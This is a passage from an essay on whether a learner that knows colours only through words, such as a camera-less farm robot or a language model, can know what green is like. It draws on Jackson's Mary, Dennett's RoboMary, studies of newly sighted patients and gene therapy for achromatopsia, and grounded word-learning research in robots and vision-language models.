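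Some defenders of phenomenal concepts would disagree. Gilbert Harman, whom Ball quotes, thought that a person has the full concept of red only if seeing red things leads them directly to apply it, and concluded that blind people lack the full concept. On that view, the robot has at best part of the meaning of "green". But then a blind greengrocer and her sighted customer would have different concepts of the peas' colour, even though they agree on what it is, can correct each other and would accept the same evidence that one of them was wrong. It seems simpler to say that they mean the same thing and that the customer knows something about it that the greengrocer doesn't.

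The argument from deference is therefore more convincing about what the robot's word means than about how well the robot understands it, because deference sets a low standard. Most people would say that Joe doesn't really know what "H₂O" means. The robot can talk about green far more competently than Joe can talk about H₂O. But a chemistry teacher could give Joe what he lacks by talking to him, whereas the farmer can talk to the robot for years without enabling it to recognise or imagine green.

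### Whether she could work it out

Daniel Dennett denies that Mary has to learn anything when she leaves. In *Sweet Dreams* (2005), he repeats an ending he first gave the story in 1991. Mary's captors try to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. She recognises the trick at once because she has already worked out exactly how blue and yellow would each affect her nervous system and what thoughts she would have as a result.

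Dennett treats his ending and Jackson's as little fantasies with equal authority, so he isn't claiming to prove that Mary could do it. He says Jackson's seems more plausible because people imagine someone who knows a lot about colour vision when they should imagine someone who knows everything. In his view, no one has given an argument that Mary couldn't work out how red looks. He asks why a few billion words shouldn't be enough to convey red, when a few can tell someone what to expect from a triangle and a novelist may convey Paris by moonlight in a few thousand.

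The philosopher William Lycan answered that people can only say "It's like... this". Dennett replied that this shows how hard the task is, but Jackson needs it to be impossible. He recalls his earlier example of a Jell-O box torn in half. The torn edge is so irregular that the only practical way to identify its shape is to fit the other half against it. Nobody could describe the edge over the phone, but only because it contains so much information.

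This is a reasonable demand for an argument, but the comparisons favour Dennett's side. A long enough list of coordinates would describe the torn edge because everyone already knows how to describe shapes, and a learner may already know the parts of a triangle. If green has no parts, as Locke held, a billion more words may bring the listener no closer to knowing how it looks. For Dennett to be right, the experience of green must have a hidden structure that a description could capture. Vision scientists have found plenty of structure in how the brain processes colour, but nobody has yet used it to tell a person how an unfamiliar colour looks.

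Dennett's Mary can do this only because she knows everything about colour vision, including how her own brain would react. The farmer's answers about vegetables contain almost none of that knowledge.

### A robot that rewrites itself

Dennett turned Mary into a robot to show how such a feat might be possible. RoboMary is a Mark 19, a robot model that normally sees in colour, but she has black-and-white cameras until her colour ones arrive. The rest of her hardware can handle colour, which all Mark 19s code in the same million shades. She learns everything about how other Mark 19s see. She then writes a program that looks up the usual colour of whatever is in front of her, such as a ripe banana, and inserts the code for that colour into the right part of the picture. To check her work, she compares the numbers in her memory with those in the memories of normal Mark 19s looking at the same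 things. When her colour cameras are installed and she turns the program off, she notices no difference and has to check that the new cameras are in.

An obvious complaint is that RoboMary cheated by giving herself colour experiences early, so Dennett describes a second version. Here, her makers lock the part of her memory that holds colours, so that it can store only shades of grey. RoboMary uses spare memory to build a complete model of herself without the lock. She looks at a tomato, which appears grey, and records all her reactions (state A). She then works out how her model would react to the same tomato in colour (state B), notes every difference between the two states, and puts herself into state B.

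State B is the state that an experience of red would have caused, not the experience itself. It includes all the same expectations, associations and readiness to react. Dennett says that RoboMary now knows what it is like to see a red tomato, and that colour will not surprise her when someone unlocks her.

Dennett points out that the objection that robots have no experiences assumes what Jackson was trying to prove, since many physicalists think that people are a kind of robot. A better objection starts from Jackson's remark that Mary wouldn't need any special feat if physicalism were true. RoboMary has all the facts before she changes herself, so if she knows what red is like only afterwards, the facts alone were not enough. Dennett could answer that changing its own state is how a machine like this works things out. But the story supports Lewis at least as well as it supports Dennett, because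 RoboMary had a full description and no template, and she found a way to make the template from the description.

On either reading, RoboMary undermines the assumption that no description could supply what seeing supplies. Mary could read a perfect account of what her neurons would do if she saw green, but reading it wouldn't make them do it. A program, however, may be able to read and rewrite the numbers that determine how it reacts, so it could use a description of a state as instructions for entering it. If a text listed the relevant settings of a machine that had seen green things, another machine with the same design could install them and end up in the same state as if it had seen green things itself.

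The farm robot can't do this with what the farmer tells it, because "Yes, the lettuce is green" doesn't describe any machine's settings. The robot would also need an internal system for representing colours, which RoboMary had from the start. Even if it copied a Mark 19's settings, it would learn at most what green is like for a Mark 19, which might be nothing like what the farmer sees.

Even then, without a camera, it would know what green looks like but couldn't recognise green things, whereas the machine with a cheap colour sensor can recognise them without knowing what green looks like.

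### Why Jackson changed his mind

By 1998 Jackson had given up the knowledge argument. He had held that the qualities Mary learns about have no effects in the physical world. But if so, they had no influence on what he wrote about them. In an interview with James Garvey, *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* (2011), he said he had come to see his defence of this position as "a triumph of philosophical ingenuity over common sense".

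In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson argues that purely physical causes take Mary from not knowing what red is like to knowing it. People's opinions about their experiences shouldn't go beyond what the causes of those opinions can justify, so what Mary learns shouldn't go beyond the physical facts either. He also says it was always a mistake to think that a person must have seen red to know what it is like. Experience leaves a trace in memory, and a false trace would give the same knowledge. This fits RoboMary, who in effect gives herself such a trace.

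But physicalists still had to explain a difference that Jackson describes in *Mind and Illusion*. Learning about the forces between water molecules teaches a person about boiling, while learning facts about the brain doesn't seem to teach them about seeing red in the same way. Jackson's explanation is that experience represents things as being a certain way. When a tomato looks red, it seems very similar to blood, unlike the sky, closer to pink things than to black ones, and likely to grab attention. People usually have to collect such facts about relationships from many places, but experience gives them all at once, so they seem like a single, simple quality that the physical account leaves out. Jackson told Garvey that on some days of the week he thought tomatoes really had these relationships, and on the others he thought colour was a useful illusion.

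This is the most encouraging of the replies for a machine that learns from words, because people can state relationships in words. The robot could learn that red things resemble blood more than they resemble the sky, and blind people and language models already know many relationships like this. If Jackson is now right, they know part of what sighted people learn by seeing red. Yet he still accepts that Mary enters a new state when she leaves the room, in which she sees these relationships instead of having to piece them together. The robot can list them without ever being in that state.

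### Two people who see different greens

The *inverted spectrum* is a much older thought experiment. Locke supposed that a violet might look to one man as a marigold looks to another. Both men would have learned colour names from the same flowers, so they would use the same name for each flower's colour and never discover the difference.

Suppose the farmer's neighbour sees red where the farmer sees green, and green where the farmer sees red. In CIELab terms, the neighbour's experience of each colour has the opposite sign of a\*, the coordinate that runs from green to red. A leaf green at (50, −40, 30) looks to him as a dull red at (50, 40, 30) looks to the farmer. Yellow, at (80, 0, 80), looks the same to both because its a\* is zero. The leaf is √(30² + 40² + 50²), or about 71 units, from yellow for both men. Every other distance is also the same, so they would give identical answers to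 every question about which colours are alike.

The lopsided range of colours complicates this inversion. A computer screen's most vivid green is much lighter than its most vivid red, so when the neighbour looked at that green, he would have to experience a red lighter than any equally vivid red the farmer could see on his screen. If both men had exactly the same set of experiences but had them in response to different things, they would judge some similarities between colours differently, and careful questions could reveal this. An undetectable inversion therefore probably requires one man to have experiences that the other never has, which makes it stranger than Locke's version but not obviously impossible.

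If such a neighbour is possible, neither he nor the farmer is using "green" incorrectly. They presumably mean the same thing by the word, in which case its meaning doesn't include how green looks to either of them. A robot that failed to find out how lettuce looks to the farmer would be no worse off in this respect than the neighbour.

*Functionalists*, who hold that a mental state's causes and effects make it the state it is, tend to doubt that the case makes sense. If the two men's states share every cause and effect, down to the smallest association, functionalists see no difference that "how it looks" could describe.

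### Sunglasses that describe the view

In *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*, the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert (2025) uses less exotic cases, of people he calls *sensory mimics*, to argue that behaviour can't show whether someone has a particular kind of experience. Alice has gone blind and wears sunglasses that quietly and constantly describe what is in front of her. She can find her way around, compliment a friend on a new haircut and remark on a lurid sunset. Bob has gone deaf and reads descriptions of sounds on his glasses. Simple versions of such glasses are already on sale. Charlene was born unable to feel pain and wears a suit that alerts her when something is injuring her and where. She says "Ow, my leg!" because it is the quickest way to let others know.

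Together with his glasses, Bob takes in the same sounds as a hearing person and gets much the same facts from them, yet he hears nothing. Schubert thinks Bob would still hear nothing if surgeons moved the electronics into his skull, as long as he received only written words. He concludes that experience requires the words to be tied to the sensory patterns they describe. Alice gets only statements, whereas a sighted person has a constantly updated model of the scene, in which every visible point has its own colour and brightness and also belongs to something, such as a lettuce. The sighted person can go back to any part of the model and notice more.

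Schubert concludes that engineers could build two kinds of capable robot. One would keep its sensory processing separate and pass only statements to the system that makes decisions. It could behave much as people do while experiencing nothing. The other would tie its descriptions to a detailed sensory model and might have experiences like a person's, though he says nobody could yet predict this with confidence. He thinks language models without senses have no experiences. He also thinks the arrangement of colours in colour space limits what the experience of green could be like but does not explain why there is any experience at all.

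The farm robot is a mimic of this sort. The farmer does the job of Alice's sunglasses, but is slower and more forgetful. Alice and Bob are imperfect models for the robot, though, because each lost a sense later in life. When the glasses describe a lurid sunset, Alice can't see it but can remember what sunsets look like, whereas the robot has never known how any colour looks. Charlene, who has never felt pain, is a closer match.

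A functionalist can accept nearly everything Schubert says about the mimics, because the mimics don't work the way sighted and hearing people do. Dennett had earlier urged anyone with a theory of consciousness to keep asking of each mental event, "And then what happens?" A sighted person who glances at a lettuce can notice a yellowing edge that nobody has mentioned, compare two leaves of nearly the same shade, and recognise one of those shades an hour later. Alice can do these things only if her glasses happen to say the right words, and Schubert suspects that she would have trouble picking things up. The mimics therefore show that conversation and everyday competence are poor evidence of experience, but not that two people could work the same way throughout and differ in experience.

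Schubert's own proposal also concerns how a system organises and uses information, so a functionalist could adopt it. The two sides would disagree only about a case in which much better sunglasses gave Alice every reaction, memory and power of comparison that a sighted person has. Dennett would say she then lacked nothing, as he says of the locked RoboMary. Schubert's argument doesn't settle that case, because those sunglasses would give her more than statements.

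## People who see a colour for the first time

Nobody has grown up like Mary, but surgeons have given sight to people born blind, and gene therapy has given a few people with no colour vision their first signals from cones. These patients' reactions help show whether someone who knows a lot about a quality can recognise it the first time they see it.

### A cube and a sphere

The Dublin lawyer William Molyneux asked Locke a similar question in the late seventeenth century. A man born blind has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If he suddenly gains his sight and looks at both objects, can he say which is which before he touches them? Molyneux and Locke thought he couldn't. According to *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, George Berkeley agreed, and held that sight would give the man a new set of ideas, quite different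 from those of touch.

This man has an advantage over someone who has only heard about green. He already knows the shapes by touch, and a cube's corners can be felt as well as seen. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* explains that, on a standard reading, Molyneux was asking whether sight and touch share a spatial structure. If they do, the man should recognise the cube without working anything out, much as people can tell that a flash and a tap happen together. Green has no counterpart in touch, so he might fail with colours even if he succeeded with the cube.

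People who could settle the question are rare, because doctors in rich countries usually find and treat curable blindness in infancy. Project Prakash looks for children in India who never got that treatment. In 2011 Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues reported on five of its patients, aged 8 to 17. Four had been born with dense cataracts and one with cloudy corneas. Before surgery, all five could tell light from dark and two could also tell where a bright light came from, but none could make out shapes.

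Within 48 hours of surgery on the first eye, each patient did a matching task with simple solid shapes from a children's set, which were large to allow for blurred sight. The patient felt or saw a sample shape and then had to pick it out from a pair, so guessing would be right about half the time. Patients scored 98% on average when they felt both the sample and the pair, and 92% when they saw both. When they felt the sample and had to find it by sight, they scored 58%, which was not reliably better than guessing.

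Three of the patients later repeated the touch-to-sight test with new shapes, one after five days, one after a week and one after almost five months. All three now did clearly better than chance, though nobody had trained them in the meantime.

The 92% score was meant to show that the patients could see the shapes well enough for a fair test. The philosopher John Schwenkler doubts this. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* reports his objection that patients could have matched two views of a block by a crude feature, such as the number of lines, without seeing it as a solid shape. If so, they failed because they couldn't yet see the blocks as solid shapes, and nobody knows how they would have done if they could. Held and colleagues also left this possibility open. They doubted that the patients had learned to see in three dimensions within days, and thought it more likely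 that they had learned to match the corners and edges they felt with how those looked.

For someone who knows colours only from words, the quick improvement may matter more than the first failure. Suppose the blind greengrocer gained normal sight. She could recognise a lettuce by touch and then look at it. Since she already knows that lettuces are green, she should learn roughly which colour people call "green". If she learned blue in the same way, she could work out the other hues on the six-colour circle from what she knows about which colours are alike. Her years of conversation could help her learn colour words much faster than a toddler does.

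### Gene therapy for people without working cones

About one person in 30,000 has achromatopsia. People with the complete form have no working cones. They see with their rods, the receptor cells that other people use in dim light, so they see the world in blurry shades of grey and find daylight glaring. They grow up hearing colour words, and the one whom Shepard and Cooper tested had a nearly normal idea of which colours are alike.

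They are also closer to Mary than a person with normal eyes in a black-and-white room would be. Thompson (1992) pointed out in *Novel Colours* that someone in such a room would still see colours when she dreamed or rubbed her eyes. He suggested making Mary completely colour-blind from birth and having surgeons operate on her while she is unconscious.

The real treatment uses a virus to carry a working copy of the faulty gene into the cones of one eye. *Cortical visual mapping following ocular gene augmentation therapy for achromatopsia* (McKyton, Averbukh and colleagues, 2021) reports that two treated adults became able to detect red. They did no better than before at arranging colours in order, and brain scans up to a year after treatment showed no activity in the regions that specialise in colour.

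The neuroscientist Ayelet McKyton first heard of such a change from a patient who had seemed to gain nothing from treatment some months earlier. McKyton recalls in DeMarco's *Restoring color vision with gene therapy* that the patient sent her a photo of a bedspread with red flowers and wrote, "Wow, this looks glowing. Can you tell me what color it is?"

*Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia* (McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues, 2023) compared the treated and untreated eyes of three adults and a seven-year-old child with achromatopsia. Standard clinical tests detected no colour vision in these patients, so the researchers designed more sensitive ones. In one test, patients had to find a coloured stripe among stripes of different greys. Someone with only rods sees the coloured stripe as another grey, so they can't identify it by its lightness. None of the patients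 could find it with the untreated eye, but all four could find a red stripe with the treated eye. One could also find yellow, and one of the adults could find yellow and cyan.

The patients were slow to find a red circle among grey ones, though. They had to search for it, and took longer when there were more circles. For most people, the red circle stands out at once, however many grey ones there are.

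The adults often said they had no suitable words for what they saw. When the researchers pressed them for a description, they said the red "glows differently, shines, or appears on a different plane than the background", according to the researchers' account quoted in ScienceAlert's *People with complete color blindness given their first sight of color*. McKyton told DeMarco that nobody yet knew whether the patients could tell one colour from another.

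### Whether the patients recognised red

The patient with the bedspread presumably knew that blood and ripe tomatoes are red, yet she had to ask what colour the flowers were. Her question is some evidence that an ordinary person's verbal knowledge of red isn't enough to recognise it on first sight. But this is only one case, and a hard one, because flowers on a bedspread can be any colour, whereas she could have guessed the colour of a tomato in a photo. She also seems to have had just one new impression and nothing to compare it with. Knowing that red is closer to orange than to green doesn't help if orange and green both look grey.

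A patient who knew more vision science might have guessed correctly. Rods barely respond to long wavelengths, so working cones should make the most difference to red. Dennett's Mary reasons this way to catch her captors out with the blue banana. But the science was less useful for predicting how red would look. McKyton's team expected red to seem lighter after treatment. It did for the child but not for the three adults, who reported a glow that the team had not predicted. Dennett could fairly reply that the researchers were far from knowing everything about colour vision.

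It is also unclear whether the glow was a colour at all. Jackson's Fred sees a difference between tomatoes that nobody else can see, and Thompson asks why we should call what Fred sees an extra hue rather than something like shimmer or lustre. Thompson draws on Wittgenstein's idea that whether something is a colour depends at least partly on its place among the other colours. Orange, for example, has to resemble red and yellow more than it resembles blue. The patients' descriptions sound very much like descriptions of shimmer or lustre, and no test has shown that what they see is related to other colours in this way.

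A similar dispute arose over squirrel monkeys. Gene therapy gave adult monkeys with red-green colour blindness a third type of cone, and afterwards they could find coloured discs they had missed before. *Testing Vision Is Not Testing For Vision* objects that the altered cones had become more sensitive to long wavelengths, which could explain the monkeys' success even if their brains treated the signals as before and they saw no new colour. The patients could at least describe a change in how things looked, but their reports don't show that red looked to them as it looks to other people.

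There are several reasons why gene therapy might not restore colour vision in people with achromatopsia. Jackson (2023) reports in *Gene therapy to restore color vision in complete achromatopsia patients shows modest improvement* that the researchers think the rods may keep working in daylight and drown out the signals from the cones. Cones that don't work also gradually die, and the brain has developed without them. DeMarco describes a study of 17 people with achromatopsia in which the part of the visual cortex that normally serves the centre of the retina, where there are only cones, was silent during scans. If Mary's brain had developed like this, her first tomato might have been just as puzzling, whether or not physicalism is true.

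Treating younger patients might avoid some of these problems, and there is some evidence that the brain can use the new signals. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* tested four treated children aged 10 to 15 with patterns designed to be invisible to rods. Between 6 and 14 months after treatment, two of them could detect even the faintest patterns, but only with the treated eye, and their visual cortex had begun to respond to cone signals. The other two had not changed. The two who improved were no younger than the others, so age doesn't explain the difference.

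Maimon-Mor, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroplasticity in a human rod-only visual system receiving cone rescuing gene therapy*, found cone signals in the visual cortex of most of seven patients treated between the ages of 8 and 16. Two of the patients took a range of colour tests, and they differed in what they had recovered and what they experienced.

Larger trials have been less encouraging. The review *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia* describes one with 23 participants, in which six showed some improvement in colour vision and one reported being better at telling colours apart. A later review, *Current clinical applications of AAV-mediated gene therapy*, says the same trial found no consistent sign of benefit.

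### A blue-green outside the normal range

The laser experiment by Fong and colleagues avoids the problem of abnormal development because all five viewers had normal colour vision. The laser excited M cones and as little else as possible. The researchers called the colour of pure M-cone activity "olo", and came as close to it as their equipment allowed.

The researchers first mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each viewer's retina and identified each one as L, M or S. During the experiment, the viewer looked at a fixed point while infrared light tracked the eye's tiny movements. A laser delivered about 100,000 pulses a second, timed to hit the M cones as they moved. The viewer saw a small coloured square off to one side, about as wide as a little finger at arm's length.

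Fong and colleagues estimate that only a third of the light that cones captured stayed in the target cells, and that the rest went to their neighbours. Suppose a third of all cones are M cones, each M cone is sent one unit of light, and the stray light spreads evenly across all cones. For every three cones, two-thirds of a unit escapes, which adds 2/9 of a unit to each. An M cone then gets 1/3 + 2/9, or 5/9 of a unit, and every other cone gets 2/9. Each M cone would therefore get two and a half times as much light as each of the other cones, which would get none in ideal olo.

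Even this produced a colour beyond the natural range. The viewers made 222 colour matches, using dials to adjust a second square until it looked the same as the laser's. In the most important test, the second square could show light of nearly a single wavelength, which gives the most saturated colours in nature. No setting matched olo until the viewers diluted it with white light. It then matched wavelengths between 501 and 512 nanometres, the most vivid natural teals. Since the viewers had to dilute olo to match these teals, undiluted olo must be more saturated than any of them. When the researchers aimed the pulses two cones off target, the square went back to the laser's ordinary colour.

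The objection that olo is only a very saturated green is partly right. Viewers called it "teal", "green", "blue-greenish" and "green, a little blue", and gave it the top saturation score of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for single-wavelength light of a similar hue. Thompson distinguishes a new shade of a familiar hue from a truly novel hue, which would resemble red, green, yellow and blue in some way without being reddish, greenish, yellowish or bluish. Olo is new only in the first sense. The objection doesn't affect the matching results, which concern how saturated olo is and don't depend on its being a new hue.

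We therefore learn little about Fred or Mary from olo, but it contrasts usefully with the glowing bedspread. Olo's viewers could describe it because they had seen teal all their lives. Three of the five were also co-authors, who knew the purpose of the experiment but not which condition they were seeing. David Hume thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could work out how the missing shade would look. Similarly, the description "teal, but more vivid than any you have seen" probably gives a sighted person a fair idea of olo, while the farm robot would learn from it another fact about colour words.

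Fong and colleagues suggest an experiment that would come closer to Fred's case. Their laser could send a colour-blind person's brain the signals it would get if some of his cones contained the missing pigment. If it worked, the colour-blind gardener might see the difference between red and green for the first time, after decades of using both words. The experimenters could show him one patch of each and ask which was green. He can already see blue and knows that green is closer to it than red is, so he could choose the patch that looked closer to blue. If he chose wrongly, though, the reason might be that his brain had developed without that contrast, rather than a gap in what he had learned from words.

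## Machines that can both ask and look

Fitting the farmer's robot with a camera would take an afternoon, which is much easier than using a virus or a laser to give a person a new kind of cone. The robot could then photograph each vegetable when asking about it and look for what the green ones had in common. Engineers have been building robots that learn words in roughly this way since the 1990s.

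### Robots that learn words by talking

In Luc Steels's Talking Heads experiment, which began in 1999, pairs of programs played a guessing game while viewing a whiteboard of coloured shapes through cameras. One program chose a shape, found a feature that set it apart, and invented a word for that feature if it didn't already have one. The other program guessed which shape the word meant, and the first pointed to the right one if the guess was wrong. After many games, the programs shared a vocabulary that nobody had given them. A few years later, Deb Roy's robot Ripley, at MIT, could follow spoken requests about objects on a table. It linked colour words to its camera images, and "heavy" to the force its arm measured when lifting something.

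*Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog* (Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that asks about words as well as objects. A robot had already looked at, grasped, lifted, lowered, dropped, pressed and pushed 32 objects, recording sounds and forces. In a demonstration, a person asked for a "rattling container" from another room. The robot asked whether "rattling" was a property of objects and whether it meant the same as "empty". Then it asked for something nearby that rattled and something that didn't. The person held up a pill jar and a container half full of beans as examples, and a water bottle as the counterexample. The robot then went to the other room and picked out the right container.

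The robot trained a separate classifier for each combination of action and sense, and gave the most weight to the ones that best matched people's answers. "Yellow" came to depend mainly on how objects looked, and "rattling" on how they sounded when dropped. The farmer's robot has hands and a microphone, so it could learn "rattling" in the same way, but not "yellow" or "green".

Thomason and colleagues' robot learned 25 concepts from people online, but the benefits were modest. Users rated it as more usable after training. It also needed fewer questions to understand where to go, an average of 1.35 instead of 3.02, but this difference could be due to chance because so few users completed their tasks correctly.

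*Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, dating from the early 2010s, that connects a colour word to a camera image through two separate links. The first connects the word "red" to an internal symbol, such as R43, and the second connects R43 to a region of colour measurements. The agent learns both from an instructor who shows it foam blocks. It doesn't assume that "red" is a colour, so the instructor could teach it to use the word for a shape instead. The farmer's robot can form the first link but not the second.

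### From an unknown word to an apple in a basket

A more recent system, *SECURE* (Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues, 2025), shows how a robot can get from an unfamiliar word to the right action. The researchers told a robot arm to put "the two granny smith apples" in a basket. The robot's object detector could find apples but couldn't tell one variety from another.

The robot first adds the new word to its vocabulary. If it has no information about what the word means, it gives each object a 50% chance of being an example. Then it decides whether to ask a question or try the task. It scores a successful attempt as 1 and a failed one as −1, so if the probability of success is p, the expected score is 2p − 1. If any two of six apples on the table could be the Granny Smiths, there are 15 possible pairs, and a guess has an expected score of 2/15 − 1, or about −0.87. Asking a question also carries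 a penalty, which grows with the number of objects the person has to point to, but here asking is clearly better than guessing.

Some questions are more informative than others. "Is this a Granny Smith?" is a membership query, and its answer carries at most one bit. If the robot says "Show me a Granny Smith," the person's answer leaves five possible pairs. If it says "Show me the two Granny Smiths," the answer leaves only one, because the robot can infer that the other four apples are other varieties.

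The robot can now connect the word with what its camera records. An image model turns the picture of each apple into a long list of numbers. The robot averages the lists for the Granny Smiths, does the same for the other apples, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a direction. It then compares each new apple's list with that direction. Suppose the lists have only two numbers, and the averages are (0.8, 0.3) for Granny Smiths and (0.2, 0.8) for the rest. The direction is then (0.6, −0.5). A new apple at (0.7, 0.2) has a cosine of 0.56 with this direction, so it is probably a Granny Smith, while one at (0.3, 0.7) has a cosine of −0.29 and probably isn't.

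The robot also learns from its mistakes. If it picks up the wrong apple, the person says, "No. This is a golden delicious," and the robot infers that the apple isn't a Granny Smith. If it announces too early that it has finished, the person points to an apple and says, "No. This is a granny smith."

Rubavicius and colleagues compared this robot with two simpler ones on a series of four such tasks, which they repeated in all 24 possible orders:

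| What the robot could do | Cost of questions and corrections | Score for identifying Granny Smiths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learn from corrections only | 7.7 | 51% |
| Also ask questions | 7.5 | 45% |
| Also infer what answers imply | 3.6 | 52% |

Drawing inferences halved the cost but made little difference to how well the robot identified the apples, which was scored on its guesses at the start of each task, including the first, when it had no examples. The cost seems to have fallen mainly because the robot asked better questions. The full system asked to see both Granny Smiths and then did the task correctly, while the robot that drew no inferences often asked to see one and then needed several corrections. In a simulated world of blocks, where the unknown words included "green" and six other colour words, the full system identified objects about 5% better than the robot that asked without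 drawing inferences and 10% better than the one that only took corrections.

A robot like this could pass the test that the farmer's robot failed. After the farmer pointed out one green block and one red one, it could sort the other eighteen without his help. Given a hundred paint cards running from green to blue, it could also find where he stops calling them green in about seven questions, by halving the range each time.

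### What a statement adds to an example

*Interactive Acquisition of Fine-grained Visual Concepts by Exploiting Semantics of Generic Characterizations* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2023) tested how much explanations help a program learn to distinguish brandy glasses, burgundy glasses and champagne coupes in computer-generated pictures. A simulated teacher corrected every mistake. In some conditions, the first time the program confused two types, it could also ask how they differed, and the teacher might answer, "Brandy glasses have short stems."

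The scores below are average precision, which is 1 if the program ranks every real example of a type above everything else:

| What the program learned from | After 5 mistakes | After 30 mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrections with the right name | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Also what the teacher's statements said | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Also what they implied | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The program did better after five mistakes with explanations than after thirty without them. The teacher was asked how two things differed, so an answer about one also implied something about the other. If brandy glasses have short stems, burgundy glasses presumably don't. A program that didn't use this implication mistook brandy glasses for burgundy glasses 91% of the time, compared with 24% for one that did.

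These programs could already recognize stems, bowls and short stems fairly well, because Park and colleagues had trained them on many examples. The explanations therefore worked much like Harnad's description of a zebra as a striped horse. Green has no such parts to describe, but statements can still make each example of it more useful. If the robot can see all the blocks on the table, it can learn from "This is the only green block" that the others are not green.

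Answering questions may also be hard work for the teacher. *EgoAsk* (2026), which compares people teaching household robots with robots asking questions, notes that questions can help a robot learn without reducing the teacher's effort.

### Learning from a child's camera

Parents seldom teach as neatly as these instructors. They talk while cooking, and often about things the child isn't looking at. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a fairly simple program could learn words from video of this kind of everyday talk. A child wore a head-mounted camera at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers took 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of video, which covered about 1% of his waking life in that period.

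The program has one network for images and another for utterances, and each produces a list of numbers. Training makes the lists more alike if the image and utterance occurred together, and less alike if they didn't. Suppose a frame of a ball has a similarity of 0.3 to "throw the ball", which someone said at that moment, and 0.2 and 0.1 to two utterances from other times. A later version of the program divides each similarity by 0.07, raises e to the result, and calculates each utterance's share of the total. The right utterance's share is 73/(73 + 17 + 4), or 77%, and training adjusts the networks to push it towards 100%. A single scene doesn't show whether "ball" means the ball or the carpet, but over many scenes the word occurs with balls more consistently than with anything else.

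To test the program, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four frames from the child's videos. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Version | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Frames with the utterances the child heard | 61.6% |
| Frames with utterances from other moments | 26.7% |
| Image network with random settings | 38.0% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% |

The program therefore learned from the match between what the child saw and heard. It did much worse with photographs of single objects on a white background, scoring 34.7% while CLIP scored 99.4%.

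One child might have been unusual, so Vong and Lake (2026) repeated the work with automatically transcribed recordings of three children in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*. On new frames from the same child's videos, the best programs scored 51%, 49% and 43%. On photographs of objects against white backgrounds, scores ranged from 28% to 37%. The parents of the child whose recordings gave the worst results often talked about things out of view.

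*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. The best program chose the right photograph 81.6% of the time, but its image network had already trained on about 1.7 billion pictures from the internet. Image networks trained only on the children's videos did far worse, although they could still sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly. The difficulty seems to have been connecting words with objects in cluttered family homes. A learner with a camera therefore also has to learn to find things in the picture.

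Only about a tenth of the utterances referred to something visible in the frame. Training on these alone raised the best score to 88.8%, and leaving them out sharply reduced the score. Children also differ from the programs in that they learn very few words in their first year and then learn much faster.

Almost all the words these researchers tested were names of objects or places. "Green" could be harder to learn this way, because the learner has to notice what a green ball shares with a lettuce rather than what it shares with other balls. A contrast with "red" helped the children who learned "chromium", but overheard speech may not include such contrasts.

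### Whether pictures improve what text teaches

*Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas, 2023) compared similar small models trained with and without images, using between 4,300 and 2.1 million captioned images. Some models received only the captions, some received the images with whole captions, and some received the images with one word of the caption at a time. With little data, the models given images with single words were better than the caption-only models at judging which words were related and at predicting features such as whether a thing is edible. By 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the caption-only models had caught up with or overtaken them. Models given images with whole captions did little or no better than those given captions alone.

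Pictures generally help models learn concrete words, but colour words were an exception. Models that learned from pictures related colour words to one another differently from how people do. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that people judge "red" and "green" to be closely related because both are colours, while the models gave too much weight to how different the colours look. If so, the models learned something true about red and green from pictures, but it was unhelpful for judging how the words are related.

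All these tests compare words with words, so they measure verbal competence. A text-only model can match a vision-language model on them and still fail to find a green block in a photograph. The results suggest that a learner with enough text may need vision mainly for recognition.

Later research on adding images to language training has had mixed results. Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025), in *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, found that training with images made a text-based model's representations of words separate more clearly by meaning, but did not do this for a speech-based model. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title about knowledge such as the fact that a lettuce is a vegetable. Language may also influence image models. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from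 Images Alone* (2026) examines how these models represent pictures of written words. Several of them were trained without labels or captions, but photographs often show shop signs and packaging, so even a model trained only on images may have learned something from language.

### First sight for a language model

A language model trained only on text and then given pictures is like Molyneux's newly sighted man. Engineers supply the pictures through an *image encoder*, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers. The language model also represents words as lists of numbers, but the two networks were trained separately, so the language model can't use the encoder's numbers for a lettuce directly. Engineers therefore train a map that converts the encoder's numbers into ones the language model can use.

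The simplest kind is a linear map, which multiplies and adds. Suppose the encoder represents a green patch as (1, 0) and a blue one as (0, 1), while the language model represents "green" as (1, 3) and "blue" as (5, 1). The map that turns (x, y) into (x + 5y, 3x + y) matches both pairs. If the encoder then represents a turquoise patch as (0.5, 0.5), the map turns this into (3, 2), halfway between "green" and "blue". If the model has learned from text to put "turquoise" there, it can name the colour without a labelled example of it.

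Two pairs are enough here because the encoder uses only two numbers and the colours line up perfectly. Real encoders use hundreds or thousands of numbers, and text-only models match human colour space only loosely.

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained a slightly more complicated map, which can bend the space as well as stretch and turn it. They trained it on one million captioned images and left the encoder and the language model unchanged. Each picture becomes 576 items in the language model's input, where words would normally go. They then trained the models further on 3.5 million examples of instructions and answers, about two million of which included images.

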